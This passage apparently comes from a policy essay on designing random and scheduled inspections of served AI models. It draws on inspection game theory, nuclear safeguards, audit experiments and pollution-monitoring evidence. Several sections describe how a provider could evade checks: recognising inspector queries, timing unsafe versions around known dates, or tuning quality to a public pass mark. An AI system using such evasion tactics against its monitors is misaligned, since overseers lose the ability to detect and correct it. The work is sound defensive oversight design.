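The first formula is valid only if every moment has the same chance of selection. Office hours cover about a quarter of the week, so an inspector who works only then leaves the other three quarters untested. A provider that noticed this pattern could serve an unapproved version every night and weekend without risk of detection, and the calculated probability would be meaningless. The nuclear calculations had a similar problem. According to Sanborn and Lu, critics pointed out in 1991 that the detection probabilities published for the mailbox scheme might not hold in practice, for instance because holding times would be too short, and the field trials proved them right.

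The inspector also has to choose T without knowing how long a violation will last. Using the average duration overstates the chance of catching one. Suppose half of all unsafe changes last 3 days and half last 57, for an average of 30. Twelve checks catch 9% of the short ones and 87% of the long ones, or 48% overall, compared with the 64% calculated from the average. A designer should therefore state the goal for a particular duration, such as "50% for any change that lasts 30 days or more", and acknowledge that most shorter ones will be missed.

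Violations also differ in size, and nuclear researchers have used simulation to study how this affects detection. In the method described by Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022) in *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, a computer draws a random sample from a store in which some items are defective, simulates measurements that may or may not reveal the defect, and records whether the inspection succeeded. The detection probability is the share of successful inspections over many trials.

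*Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance of detecting a theft from an imaginary pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins. A thief needs about 384 pins to obtain 8 kg of plutonium. The inspectors make 25 measurements with an instrument that can detect a single missing pin, 65 with one that detects a loss of about 30% of the pins, and 10 with one that detects only an empty assembly. The thief's best strategy is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just below the second instrument's threshold, which makes the chance of detection about 13%. Taking one more pin from each assembly would reach that threshold and, by the same arithmetic, raise the chance to about 40%.

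A provider that knew an inspector's pass mark could do the same by lowering a model's quality to that mark and no further. Using a single value of s hides this, because sensitivity depends on how bad the violation is. *Stochastic Model Simulation* assumes the thief knows the thresholds exactly, which makes the drop unusually sharp, but any test with a public pass mark creates this incentive.

The IAEA has traditionally assumed that a thief takes the same amount from every item. Joyce and colleagues tested this assumption on a second imaginary pond with 2,000 assemblies and a sampling plan designed for a 50% detection probability. A thief who took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of another 10 faced a 91% chance of detection, so in this example the assumption did not overstate the chance of detection. They also proved that the order in which inspectors use two of the instruments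 does not affect the detection probability, correcting an error in earlier work.

The 2021 paper *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* found that relaxing the equal-theft assumption had complicated effects on measurements meant to reveal partly emptied items. It also replaced an assumed value for instrument performance with a measured one, obtained by removing plates from real fuel elements and recording the detector readings. An inspector of AI models could similarly measure s by weakening a test copy of a model by known amounts and counting how often the safety tests detect the change.

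None of these calculations allows for a provider that reacts to the checks. If the provider recognises the inspector's requests and answers them with the approved model, s is zero and extra checks achieve nothing. Even a provider that cannot recognise a check can decide how long to cheat. At 12 checks a year, there is about a 3% chance of a check on any given day, so a provider in a hurry may risk running an undeclared change for three days but not for thirty. The decision depends on how much the unsafe version earns each day and how much the provider would lose if an inspector found it.

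## Calculating whether the risk of being caught deters

A provider considering skipping a safety test has to weigh what it would gain against the chance and consequences of getting caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this view of offences to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. An inspection game also models the inspector's choice. Checks cost money, and an inspector who expects compliance would rather not spend it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), quoting an international treaty document, gives the inspector's main aim as deterring violations "by the risk of early detection".

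### The game with numbers

Suppose a provider gains 5 by releasing an update without its safety test. If an inspector catches it, it loses 50 instead. A check costs the inspector 1. An undetected violation costs the inspector, or the public it acts for, 20. A detected one costs only 5, because the unsafe version does less harm before someone withdraws it. Assume for now that a check always reveals a violation. The four possible outcomes are:

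| | Provider runs the test | Provider skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −1, provider 0 | Inspector −6, provider −50 |
| Inspector does not check | Inspector 0, provider 0 | Inspector −20, provider +5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the provider complies, and the inspector could then save money by stopping. Once the inspector stops, the provider does better by skipping the test, which gives the inspector a reason to start checking again. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

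Let p be the probability that the inspector detects a violation. A provider that skips the test expects 5(1 − p) − 50p, and a provider that complies gets 0. The two are equal when

5 − 55p = 0, so p = 1/11.

Let q be the probability that the provider skips the test. The inspector expects −1 − 5q from checking and −20q from not checking. These are equal when

1 = 15q, so q = 1/15.

The inspector therefore checks about 9% of updates, and the provider skips the test for about 7% of all updates. The inspector loses an average of 20/15, or 1.33, per update.

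If checks sometimes miss violations, the inspector has to check more updates to keep the detection probability at 1/11. With a test sensitivity of 0.8, it would have to check about 11.4% of them.

### The paradox of penalties

If a regulator doubles the penalty to 100, the provider is indifferent when 5 − 105p = 0, so the inspector needs to detect only 1 violation in 21. But the provider still skips the test 1 time in 15, because q depends only on the inspector's costs. The heavier penalty at first makes the provider comply more often. The inspector then finds fewer violations and checks less often, until skipping the test is as attractive as before.

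In this game, cheaper checks reduce violations. If the cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5, the violation rate falls from 1/15 to 1/30, because the inspector is willing to check a provider that is less likely to be cheating. Cheap tests that detect whether a model has changed would help for this reason, if a detected change leads to a safety test.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same paradox in a model of AI training in which one AI system answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, the share of acceptable answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, not on the punishment for a bad answer. They note that two systems that adjust gradually will not in general settle at the equilibrium, so they kept changing the rewards during training, which cut false answers on programming tasks by as much as 52%. A government inspectorate could also fail to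 settle if several years of clean results led to budget cuts and the cuts led to new violations.

The paradox depends on the inspector gaining nothing from the penalty. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the transport authority keeps the fines. In his model, the probability that a passenger travels without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine therefore reduces fare-dodging, because it gives the authority more reason to check. If the inspector in the example above collected the provider's penalty of 50, the violation rate would fall from 1/15 to 1/65, and doubling the penalty would reduce it to 1/115.

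An inspectorate paid out of fines would earn nothing from providers that comply, so it would have a reason to find fault with them. In the model, fines just cover the cost of checks, but in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A provider that recognised an inspector's requests would have the same advantage.

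### Announcing the inspection rate first

The inspector can escape the paradox through inspector commitment, which takes away its freedom to economise. Suppose it publicly promises to check 10% of updates, slightly more than 1/11. A provider that skips the test then expects

5 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.1 = −0.5,

so it does better to comply every time. The inspector pays 0.1 per update for checks and suffers no violations, compared with an average loss of 1.33 without commitment. Commitment makes the inspector much better off, although it checks hardly more often than before.

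The provider would be indifferent between complying and violating at a rate of exactly 1/11. Maschler, who introduced the idea, assumed that it would then comply. Bernhard von Stengel shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* that this assumption matters little, because the inspector could force the same result by raising the rate very slightly.

Heavier penalties are useful again once the inspector has committed to a rate of checking. If the penalty is 100, a promise to check 5% of updates is enough, because the provider would expect to lose 0.25 by skipping the test. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the number of checks needed to keep the provider compliant.

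The promise is hard to keep because the checks look pointless once it works and every provider complies. An inspector can then save money by quietly skipping a check, and a provider that suspects this will begin to cheat again. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel" or a similar device with a probability that others can verify. Brazil selects municipalities for audit at random, in a public draw held alongside the national lottery. A public draw for spot-checks would give away the dates, but an inspector could draw them in secret, publish a hash of the list and reveal the list at the end of the year. Anyone could then confirm that the inspector had made every check on the list. A legislature could also pay for the checks in advance and forbid the inspectorate to spend the money on anything else.

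False alarms weaken the threat slightly, because a provider that complies may be punished anyway. If a tenth of the checks on compliant providers led to a false accusation and the full penalty, a compliant provider would lose 5p on average, and the required detection probability would rise from 1/11 to 1/10. Avenhaus considers an inspector who can choose a stricter test, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. If the inspector always checks and announces the strictness in advance, its best choice is the least strict test that makes the provider comply.

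### When the number of inspections is limited

Many inspectorates make a fixed number of visits a year, and the inspected party can count them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem in 1962 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

His simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 if one goes undetected and 0 if the other side obeys the rules throughout. The provider's scores are the opposite. The second period depends on what happened in the first:

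- If the inspector used its inspection in the first period and the provider complied, nothing protects the second period. The provider violates safely, and the inspector scores −1.
- If the inspector used its inspection and the provider violated, the inspector scores +1 and the game ends.
- If the inspector waited and the provider complied, the inspector can still cover the second period. The provider complies again, and the score is 0.
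- If the inspector waited and the provider violated, the inspector scores −1.

Let p be the chance that the inspector checks in the first period. If the provider complies at first, the inspector expects −p. If the provider violates immediately, the inspector expects p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspector is safest when the two are equal:

−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3.

The inspector saves its inspection for the second period two times out of three, because an early inspection leaves the provider free to do as it likes afterwards. The inspector's expected score is then −1/3, whatever the provider does.

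Dresher worked out the value of the game for any number of periods and inspections, with a penalty equal to the gain. Von Stengel extended it to any number of violations, each with its own gain, and to penalties of other sizes. With n periods, m inspections, one intended violation and a penalty b times as large as the gain, the provider's expected share of the gain is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)],

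where C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m things from n. If the inspector commits itself to its random schedule, the provider complies as long as any inspections remain and violates as soon as they run out. The formula therefore also gives the chance that they run out early. For a year of 12 monthly periods and a penalty ten times the gain, as in the earlier example, it gives:

| Inspections available per year | Chance that they run out before the last month |
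|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1% |

An inspector with a single visit should make it in December half the time and otherwise choose evenly at random among the first 11 months. An inspector with four visits is much safer, but only because the penalty is heavy. If getting caught stopped the violation and had no other consequence, a provider facing four inspections a year would still succeed two times out of three.

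These results assume that the provider knows when an inspection has taken place. If it does not know this in Dresher's two-period game, the inspector can choose either period with equal probability, and a violation in either one has a 50% chance of being caught. The inspector's expected score rises from −1/3 to 0, which is what it would get if the provider always complied. An inspector of served models can sometimes inspect secretly by questioning a model as an ordinary customer. It should also avoid announcing clean results immediately, since the provider could use each announcement to work out how many checks remained.

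The other remedy is to have no quota. Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection instead of a number, and a constant-rate schedule does this. The inspectorate then needs a reserve for years in which chance produces more checks than usual.

In the extension to several violations, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations the provider plans or has already committed. This is useful because an inspector usually doesn't know how many violations it has missed. Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. A flat fine for every violation, regardless of the gain, would not meet this condition.

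### Whether audits change behaviour in practice

There have been no trials on deployed models, so the best evidence comes from audits of public money. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically worth about $8,800. Each project normally had a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

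Olken measured how much money went missing by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with his own estimate of the cost. For that estimate, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to work out the quantities of sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what they had earned. Because some material always disappears in construction, the team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

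In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were promised one. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it rose to 9.1 points and became significant when Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had one audit did no better than villages still waiting for their first. This suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections the auditors ordered, reduced the missing spending.

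Some of the corruption may have moved into hiring. The auditors did not examine who worked on the roads, and project officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. A provider that knew which behaviours an inspector tested might likewise take more risks with untested ones.

Official audits can also displace other kinds of scrutiny. Olken's experiment included invitations and anonymous comment forms meant to help villagers monitor the projects themselves. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that these measures greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Users and independent researchers might similarly report fewer problems with an AI model if they believed an inspectorate was watching it. That would be a serious loss, because users were the first to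 notice the faults in GPT-4o.

Olken raised the chance of an audit almost to certainty, but an experiment in Brazil used a more modest rate, closer to that of a spot-check regime. In May 2009, the national audit office told 120 municipalities that it would pick 30 of them at random for an audit a year later, according to *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017). This raised each municipality's risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

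Avis and colleagues mainly study Brazil's regular audit lottery, which began in 2003. By February 2015 it had led to 2,241 audits of 1,949 municipalities. In each audit, 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks examining accounts and inspecting public works. Because the lottery sometimes drew the same municipality again, the researchers could compare municipalities audited for the first time with those audited before. The previously audited ones had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption.

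That figure probably understates the effect of the whole programme, because the municipalities in the comparison group also knew that they might be audited. It measures how much more a mayor fears an audit after going through one. The study found no support for the alternative explanation that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better.

In both countries, random or promised audits reduced misconduct by officials who could choose whether to commit it, but much of it continued. The experiments cannot show how a large AI company would respond, since a company with lawyers and shareholders has very different things to lose than a village head does. But they do show that an inspector should not expect the complete compliance that the game predicts above 1/11. The game assumes that the provider knows it is violating the rules, estimates the odds accurately and expects punishment if caught.

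### When the provider does not know the change is unsafe

Avenhaus and Krieger exclude accidents and ordinary quality control from inspection games because nobody in them acts strategically. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was closer to an accident than to the deliberate violation in an inspection game.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that the threat of an audit does little to reduce unintended faults. Auditors there classified irregularities as either corruption or mismanagement. Mismanagement included badly completed documents and poor storage of medical equipment. Avis and colleagues found that past audits reduced corruption, but found no sign that they reduced mismanagement. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, a study of Brazilian civil servants, however, Ferrali and Kim found that the only short-run improvement after an audit was in management practices.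 It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

Carelessness lies between an accident and a deliberate violation. A provider may not know that an update is unsafe because it chose not to test it. Whether checks deter this depends on what the rules punish. Suppose 1 untested update in 20 is unsafe, and the provider gains 5 by skipping each test. If the regulator punishes only unsafe updates, a provider that skips the test expects

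5 − (1/20) × 55p.

At a detection probability of 1/11, the provider's expected gain from skipping the test is 4.75 per update, so skipping is still very profitable. Even if inspectors caught every unsafe update, the expected gain would be 2.25. The penalty of 50 is more than enough to deter a provider that knows an update is unsafe, but far too small to deter one that thinks the update is probably fine.

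If the regulator punishes skipping the test, the original calculation applies, because the provider knows whether it ran the test. A detection probability just above 1/11 is then enough to deter. A declaration log makes this rule easier to enforce, because each entry can name the safety test that covers the new version, and an inspector can ask to see the results. The rule would not have prevented the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did test.

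### When the provider misjudges the odds

Deterrence depends on how likely a provider thinks it is to be caught, which may differ from the true probability. In Brazil, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of being selected for audit in an average lottery. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors could work out the odds for one lottery but not for a whole term, because the number of lotteries depended on the federal budget. Some years had seven and others had one.

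Avis and colleagues conclude that mayors estimated their risk partly from what happened to their neighbours. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. The researchers found no such effect in municipalities without local media. Publishing the results of spot-checks would therefore probably deter providers that had not yet been checked, although the inspector might have to delay publication to avoid revealing its schedule.

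Telling everyone the true odds of an audit makes people who overestimate the risk less cautious. For this reason, Avis and colleagues found only a modest effect when they simulated informing every municipality about audits nearby. By contrast, they estimated that raising the perceived audit probability by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. An inspectorate that announces its rate should therefore set it high enough to deter a provider that believes the announced figure.

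Belief in the threat of an audit also takes time to build. Besides the announcement, each village in Olken's study received a letter from the audit agency confirming the audit. The agency also audited one village in every participating subdistrict during construction, to prove that the threat was real. A new AI inspectorate could show that its own threat is real by making more checks than it needs in its first year.

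### When the penalty is too small

In the basic game, the detection probability needed to deter cheating depends only on the ratio of the gain to the penalty. If a provider stands to gain a tenth of the penalty, the probability must be above 1/11. If a law caps the penalty but the gain from cheating keeps growing, the required probability rises quickly. The table below also gives the number of random checks per year needed to exceed that probability for violations lasting 30 days and 3 days, assuming the tests never miss a violation.

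| Gain compared with penalty | Detection probability required | Checks per year, 30-day violation | Checks per year, 3-day violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 2 | 12 |
| Half | 33% | 5 | 50 |
| Equal | 50% | 9 | 84 |
| Twice | 67% | 13 | 134 |
| Ten times | 91% | 28 | 291 |

In the first row, twelve checks a year have only about a 9% chance of catching a three-day violation. That is poor if the aim is to find the violation, but just enough to deter a provider with ten times as much to lose as to gain, so deterrence can need far fewer checks than detection. The last row shows how a low cap on penalties would remove this advantage.

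The table assumes that the provider gains a fixed amount, for example by releasing an update before a competitor. Other violations bring a gain every day they continue, such as removing a safety filter that costs money to run. On a constant-rate schedule averaging 12 checks a year, each extra day of cheating carries about a 3.3% chance of detection. The provider will stop if 3.3% of the penalty is more than a day's gain, so the penalty has to exceed about 30 days' gain. In general, the penalty has to exceed what the provider would gain in the average time between checks. If the law allows a penalty worth only ten days' gain, the inspector needs an average of at least one check every ten days.

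### When nobody enforces the penalty

Detection deters only if punishment follows. In Indonesia, almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages where officials knew that an audit was certain. Olken examined the auditors' reports to find out why. Their assessments agreed reasonably well with those of his own engineers, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or purchases made without proper tenders. These were suspicious but did not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case.

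Officials with more to lose responded more strongly. Olken estimated that the audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. In Brazil, an audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by 20%, mainly in places with their own judicial district. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to the fear of legal consequences.

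A finding against an AI provider could fail in the same way if it rests on a statistical difference between two sets of answers. To support a penalty, an inspector would need evidence of which version answered, when, and which rule it broke. The declaration log supplies part of this, because the provider cannot later deny what it declared.

A provider may also escape punishment because its own government considers it important to the economy or to military strength. That government may decline to fine the provider, or refuse to let a foreign inspectorate do so. Suppose a provider caught breaking the rules faces the penalty only a quarter of the time, and otherwise keeps its gain. In the original example, the detection probability would have to rise from 1/11 to 4/11, or 36%, to deter it. If the chance of punishment after detection is below 1/11, even certain detection will not deter the provider.

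More checks cannot deter a provider that its government would never fine, but publishing the results might help. In the Indonesian villages, much of the threat came from neighbours who heard the auditors' findings and could vote the village head out of office. Similarly, a provider can lose customers, especially in other countries, if an inspectorate they trust reports that it served an untested model.

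## Choosing between random and scheduled checks

An inspector who can afford 12 checks a year can make them on the first of every month or at random times. Suppose a check always reveals a violation present at the time. A provider that knows the monthly dates can serve an unsafe version for four weeks, restore the approved one the night before each check, and pass every time. If the checks instead come at random at a constant rate, a check is equally likely at every moment, so the provider can never serve the unsafe version without risking detection.

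The calendar is better at finding accidents. If a fault appears on an arbitrary day and stays until an inspector finds it, the next monthly check is 15 days away on average. On a constant-rate schedule with the same number of checks, the average wait is 30 days. Random gaps vary in length, and the long ones take up more of the year, so a fault is more likely to start in a long gap than a short one. If the gaps have an average length m and a standard deviation σ, the average wait is

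(m² + σ²) / 2m.

On a monthly calendar σ is 0 and the wait is m/2. On a constant-rate schedule σ equals m, so the wait is m.

An inspector can also choose a schedule between fully random and fully fixed. The schedules below all average one check every 30 days. The third column describes a provider that sees each check, starts its violation at the moment that suits it best, and does not reverse the violation.

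| Schedule | Average time to find an accidental fault | Longest average time a deliberate violator can arrange | Longest period the provider knows to be free of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known monthly dates | 15 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| One random day in each month | 17.5 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| 15-day pause after each check, then a constant rate | 19 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Six known dates and six checks at a constant rate | 22 days | 38 days | None |
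| Constant rate throughout | 30 days | 30 days | None |

Checking on one random day each month has a serious flaw. If the check falls on the first, the provider knows that it won't be checked again that month, and it can expect about half of the next month to pass before the next check.

### Why two nuclear studies reached opposite answers

The many models of inspection timing often disagree because they make different assumptions. Avenhaus and Krieger sort them by whether the inspector wants to detect a violation as early as possible or only before some critical time has passed. They also sort them by whether each side fixes its plan at the start of the year or decides as the year goes on, and by whether the other side can observe the inspections, as with site visits, or cannot, as with remote surveillance.

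*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) solved an early version of this problem, in which the inspected party cannot see the inspections and the inspector wants to minimize the worst expected delay in detecting a violation. Random timing helps because a violator can plan around a predictable inspection. Suppose an inspector makes one surprise inspection during the year and always inspects on the last day. If the surprise inspection always comes in the middle of the year, a violator can start just afterwards and go undetected for six months.

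Suppose the inspector now draws the date t at random, measured in years, with probability density 1/(1 − t) between the start of the year and t = 1 − 1/e, which is about 19 August. A violator that delays its start by a day loses a day of violation but gains a small chance that the inspection happens during that day, in which case it can continue until the end of the year. With this density the loss and the gain cancel, so every starting date up to 19 August gives the same expected duration of violation, 1/e years or about 4.4 months, and later dates give less.

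The improvement depends on secrecy. If the violator sees the inspection and starts straight after it, the same random schedule gives it an average of 7.6 months before detection, longer than the fixed mid-year date would. The risk grows with more inspections, because Diamond's optimal policies set every date from a single random number. A violator that saw the first inspection might be able to work out the rest.

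Sanborn and Lu describe a similar disagreement about inspecting ponds of spent nuclear fuel. In 1991 Canty and Avenhaus found that an inspector who visits in 4 months of the year would detect a theft sooner on average by choosing the months at random than by visiting at fixed intervals. In 1992 Sanborn studied the same case and found that a wide class of random strategies did no better than periodic visits. Canty and Avenhaus had assumed that the thief must choose when to steal before the year starts, while Sanborn allowed the thief to decide during the year based on what it had seen so far.

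Sanborn's assumption is more realistic for a provider that can tell when a check has happened, since the provider can change a system prompt on any day. The result is easy to reproduce. Twelve checks a year leave gaps that average 30 days, however they are spaced, so a change made right after a check will go undetected for 30 days on average. Random timing doesn't shorten that average, but it helps because the provider can no longer be sure of reversing the change before the next check.

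Sanborn also considered an inspector who only needs to detect a theft before a deadline, such as three months for spent fuel. The best plan is then to divide the year into three-month periods and inspect at the end of each one with a fixed probability. An inspector of served models should not copy this plan, because a provider could restore the approved version on the last day of every period in case an inspector comes, whereas stolen fuel would still be missing.

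Another argument for randomness in the nuclear literature is that it can save effort. According to Sanborn and Lu, an inspector can reach the same overall goal with many superficial visits on fixed dates or with fewer, more thorough visits at random, and the random visits tend to take less effort because every visit has overheads such as travel. This advantage matters less for a served model, which an inspector can test remotely.

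### Checks that inform and checks that deter

Economists have asked which inspection timing gives the inspected party the strongest reason to behave. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) consider a firm whose quality switches at random between high and low, and is more likely to be high if the firm makes an effort. The firm earns more when its reputation is better, and each inspection makes its true quality public. The regulator commits to an inspection policy at the start.

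If the regulator cares only about keeping up the firm's effort, random inspections at a constant rate do this with the fewest inspections, because the firm's incentive never weakens. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, it should inspect at regular intervals, because another inspection soon after the last would teach it little. When both aims matter, the best policy is to wait for a period after inspecting each firm. At the end of that period, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate.

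A pause in inspections is safer in their model than it would be for a served AI model. Their firm can only improve its odds of good quality, not set quality directly, so damage done early in a pause may still be visible at the end. A provider can change its AI model however it likes during a pause and restore it before the pause ends. An inspector might therefore pause its expensive safety tests after a clean result, but should keep making cheap checks at random.

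*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models a party that knows whether it is complying and reports this to an inspector, who can verify the report only by paying for an inspection. When the inspector cannot commit to a plan in advance, the best arrangement uses regular, predictable inspections for as long as the party reports compliance. If the party admits a breach, it pays a fine and the inspections stop until it reports that the breach is over. It pays less if it admits the breach early, so it has no reason to keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection.

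Predictable dates keep the inspector from skipping visits to save money, because the inspected party would notice a missed visit and stop making an effort. If dates are random, nobody can tell whether the inspector skipped a visit or none was due. Achim and Knoepfle prove that random inspections cost less than predictable ones once the inspector can commit to them. Their result therefore supports scheduled inspections only where the inspector cannot credibly make that commitment.

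The choice also depends heavily on how long compliance lasts. As compliance today becomes a weaker predictor of compliance next week, the cost of enforcement by predictable inspections grows without limit, because an inspection must always be imminent to have any effect. The cost of random inspections instead falls towards a fixed amount. A provider that can swap system prompts within minutes is close to the extreme where compliance today predicts nothing about next week.

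Self-reporting would still be useful alongside random checks, but it covers only the faults a provider knows about, and it needs checks to back it up. Achim and Knoepfle cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and a US congressional investigation largely blamed the crashes on weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

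In a related model, random inspections work best when the inspected party's job is to avoid a breakdown, and predictable ones work best when its job is to achieve a breakthrough. A careless operator may have an accident before a distant inspection arrives, so only an inspection that could come soon deters it. Keeping a served model safe mostly means avoiding breakdowns, which favours random timing. The argument is weaker where evidence of misconduct builds up gradually, because a party that passed yesterday would probably pass again today even if it had started to cheat. Some spacing between checks then saves money. But if a provider removes a safety filter, the effect is present from the first answer, so a check need not wait for evidence to build up.

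### Whether the evidence survives a reversal

For a served model, the choice between random and scheduled checks depends mainly on what evidence remains after the provider undoes a change. If the provider never declared the change and nobody recorded the traffic, the live service shows no trace of it. The inspector then has to query the unsafe version while it is running, so the checks have to be random.

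Scheduled checks work well if model versions are archived for longer than the gap between visits. An inspector who comes on the first of each month can then test every archived version served since the last visit, so a provider gains nothing by restoring the approved version before a check. A schedule also lets the inspector plan the work and compare one month with the next. With recorded traffic, as in MIRI's design, scheduled checks would also work for undeclared changes.

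A regime that tests both the archive and the live service can therefore review the archive on a regular schedule and check the live service at random times.

### What happened when air monitors followed a published calendar

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides good evidence on how predictable checks work when the thing being checked leaves no lasting trace. Many official monitoring sites measure particulate pollution (small particles such as soot) on only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. The EPA considered random dates too costly to administer, and chose a six-day cycle as a compromise between cost and representative results.

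*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites every day, including the days when the monitors were off. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Sites that measured every day had no such gap, and the gap disappeared from a site when its one-in-six-day monitor was retired. These comparisons make coincidence unlikely, as does the fact that hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle.

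The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit and was almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below full capacity and can probably adjust their output at short notice.

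A provider would find this kind of adjustment much easier than a county does, because a provider controls its whole service, while a county needs many factories and drivers to change their behaviour to get cleaner air on a particular day. The study does not show what random dates would have achieved, because no site used them. The gap disappears at sites with daily monitoring, which have no unwatched days, but these sites cost more to run. EPA figures from 1993 put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 with measurements every sixth day and $41,000 with daily measurements.

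### A random schedule has to stay secret

Choosing audit dates at random gives no protection if the provider learns the dates in advance. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) built a simulation that separates the effects of randomness and secrecy. A company reports a score between 0 and 1 to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The true score drifts slightly from round to round. In an audited round, the auditor compares the reported score with the true score and raises an alarm if they differ by more than the reported sample size could explain.

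The simulated company can cheat in five ways. It can report old figures, exaggerate by a constant 0.05, choose the best of several defensible measurements, exaggerate while cutting its sample from 1,000 to 100 so that the auditor must allow a wider margin of error, or exaggerate only in rounds without an audit. The table below shows how constant exaggeration and exaggeration only in unaudited rounds fared against the auditor's policies. Rounds are numbered 0 to 11, and the figures are averages over 30 runs.

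| Audit policy | Constant exaggeration found in round | Exaggeration timed around the audits |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 5 | 5.0 | Never found |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never found |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | Never found |
| Rounds 4 and 8, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never found |
| Four random rounds, dates published | 1.3 | Never found |
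| Four random rounds, dates secret | 1.3 | Found in round 2.1 on average, if the company guesses the dates |

Publishing the check dates made no difference for a company that exaggerated all the time. A company that adjusted its reports to the dates escaped detection under every policy, including the random one, when the auditor published them. When the auditor kept the dates secret, that company was caught in all 30 runs.

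The simulation uses invented data, and Burnat and Davidson did not fit it to any real company. It assigns no costs or gains to either side, so the results cannot show which strategy a rational company would choose. The main finding also follows almost directly from the rules. A company that guesses which four of the 12 rounds will be audited has a 1 in 495 chance of getting all four right, so it nearly always exaggerates in at least one audited round. The benchmark is most useful for showing that randomness and secrecy are different properties of a schedule, and that an inspectorate needs both.

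### Drawing the dates and proving that the draw was fair

Whoever schedules the checks should not carry them out or pay for them. Achim and Knoepfle point to German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the national supervisor, BaFin, schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. Since the scheduler does not bear the cost of an audit, it has no reason to put one off. For deployed models, an office attached to a court or a national audit body could schedule the checks, and a technical institute could carry them out.

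The scheduler could publish a hash of the list in January and the list itself in December, but this method has two weaknesses. With four checks a year there are only about 727 million possible lists, so a provider could hash them on an ordinary computer until it found the match. The hash also does not show that the scheduler chose the dates at random, and the scheduler might have picked a quiet week as a favour to a provider.

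A slightly more elaborate draw, built from ordinary cryptographic tools, would solve both problems:

1. Before each month, the scheduler picks a long random number, keeps it secret and publishes its hash. The number is too long for anyone to guess.
2. An event that the scheduler does not control then supplies a second number in public, for example the next national lottery draw.
3. For every hour of the coming month, the scheduler's computer combines the secret number, the lottery result and the hour, and hashes them together. It treats the result as a number between 0 and 1. If this is below 12/8,760, or about 0.0014, the inspector makes a check in that hour.
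4. The testers learn about a check only when its hour arrives.
5. After the month ends, the scheduler publishes the secret number. Anyone can compare it with the hash, repeat the calculation and see whether the inspector made every check on the list and no others.

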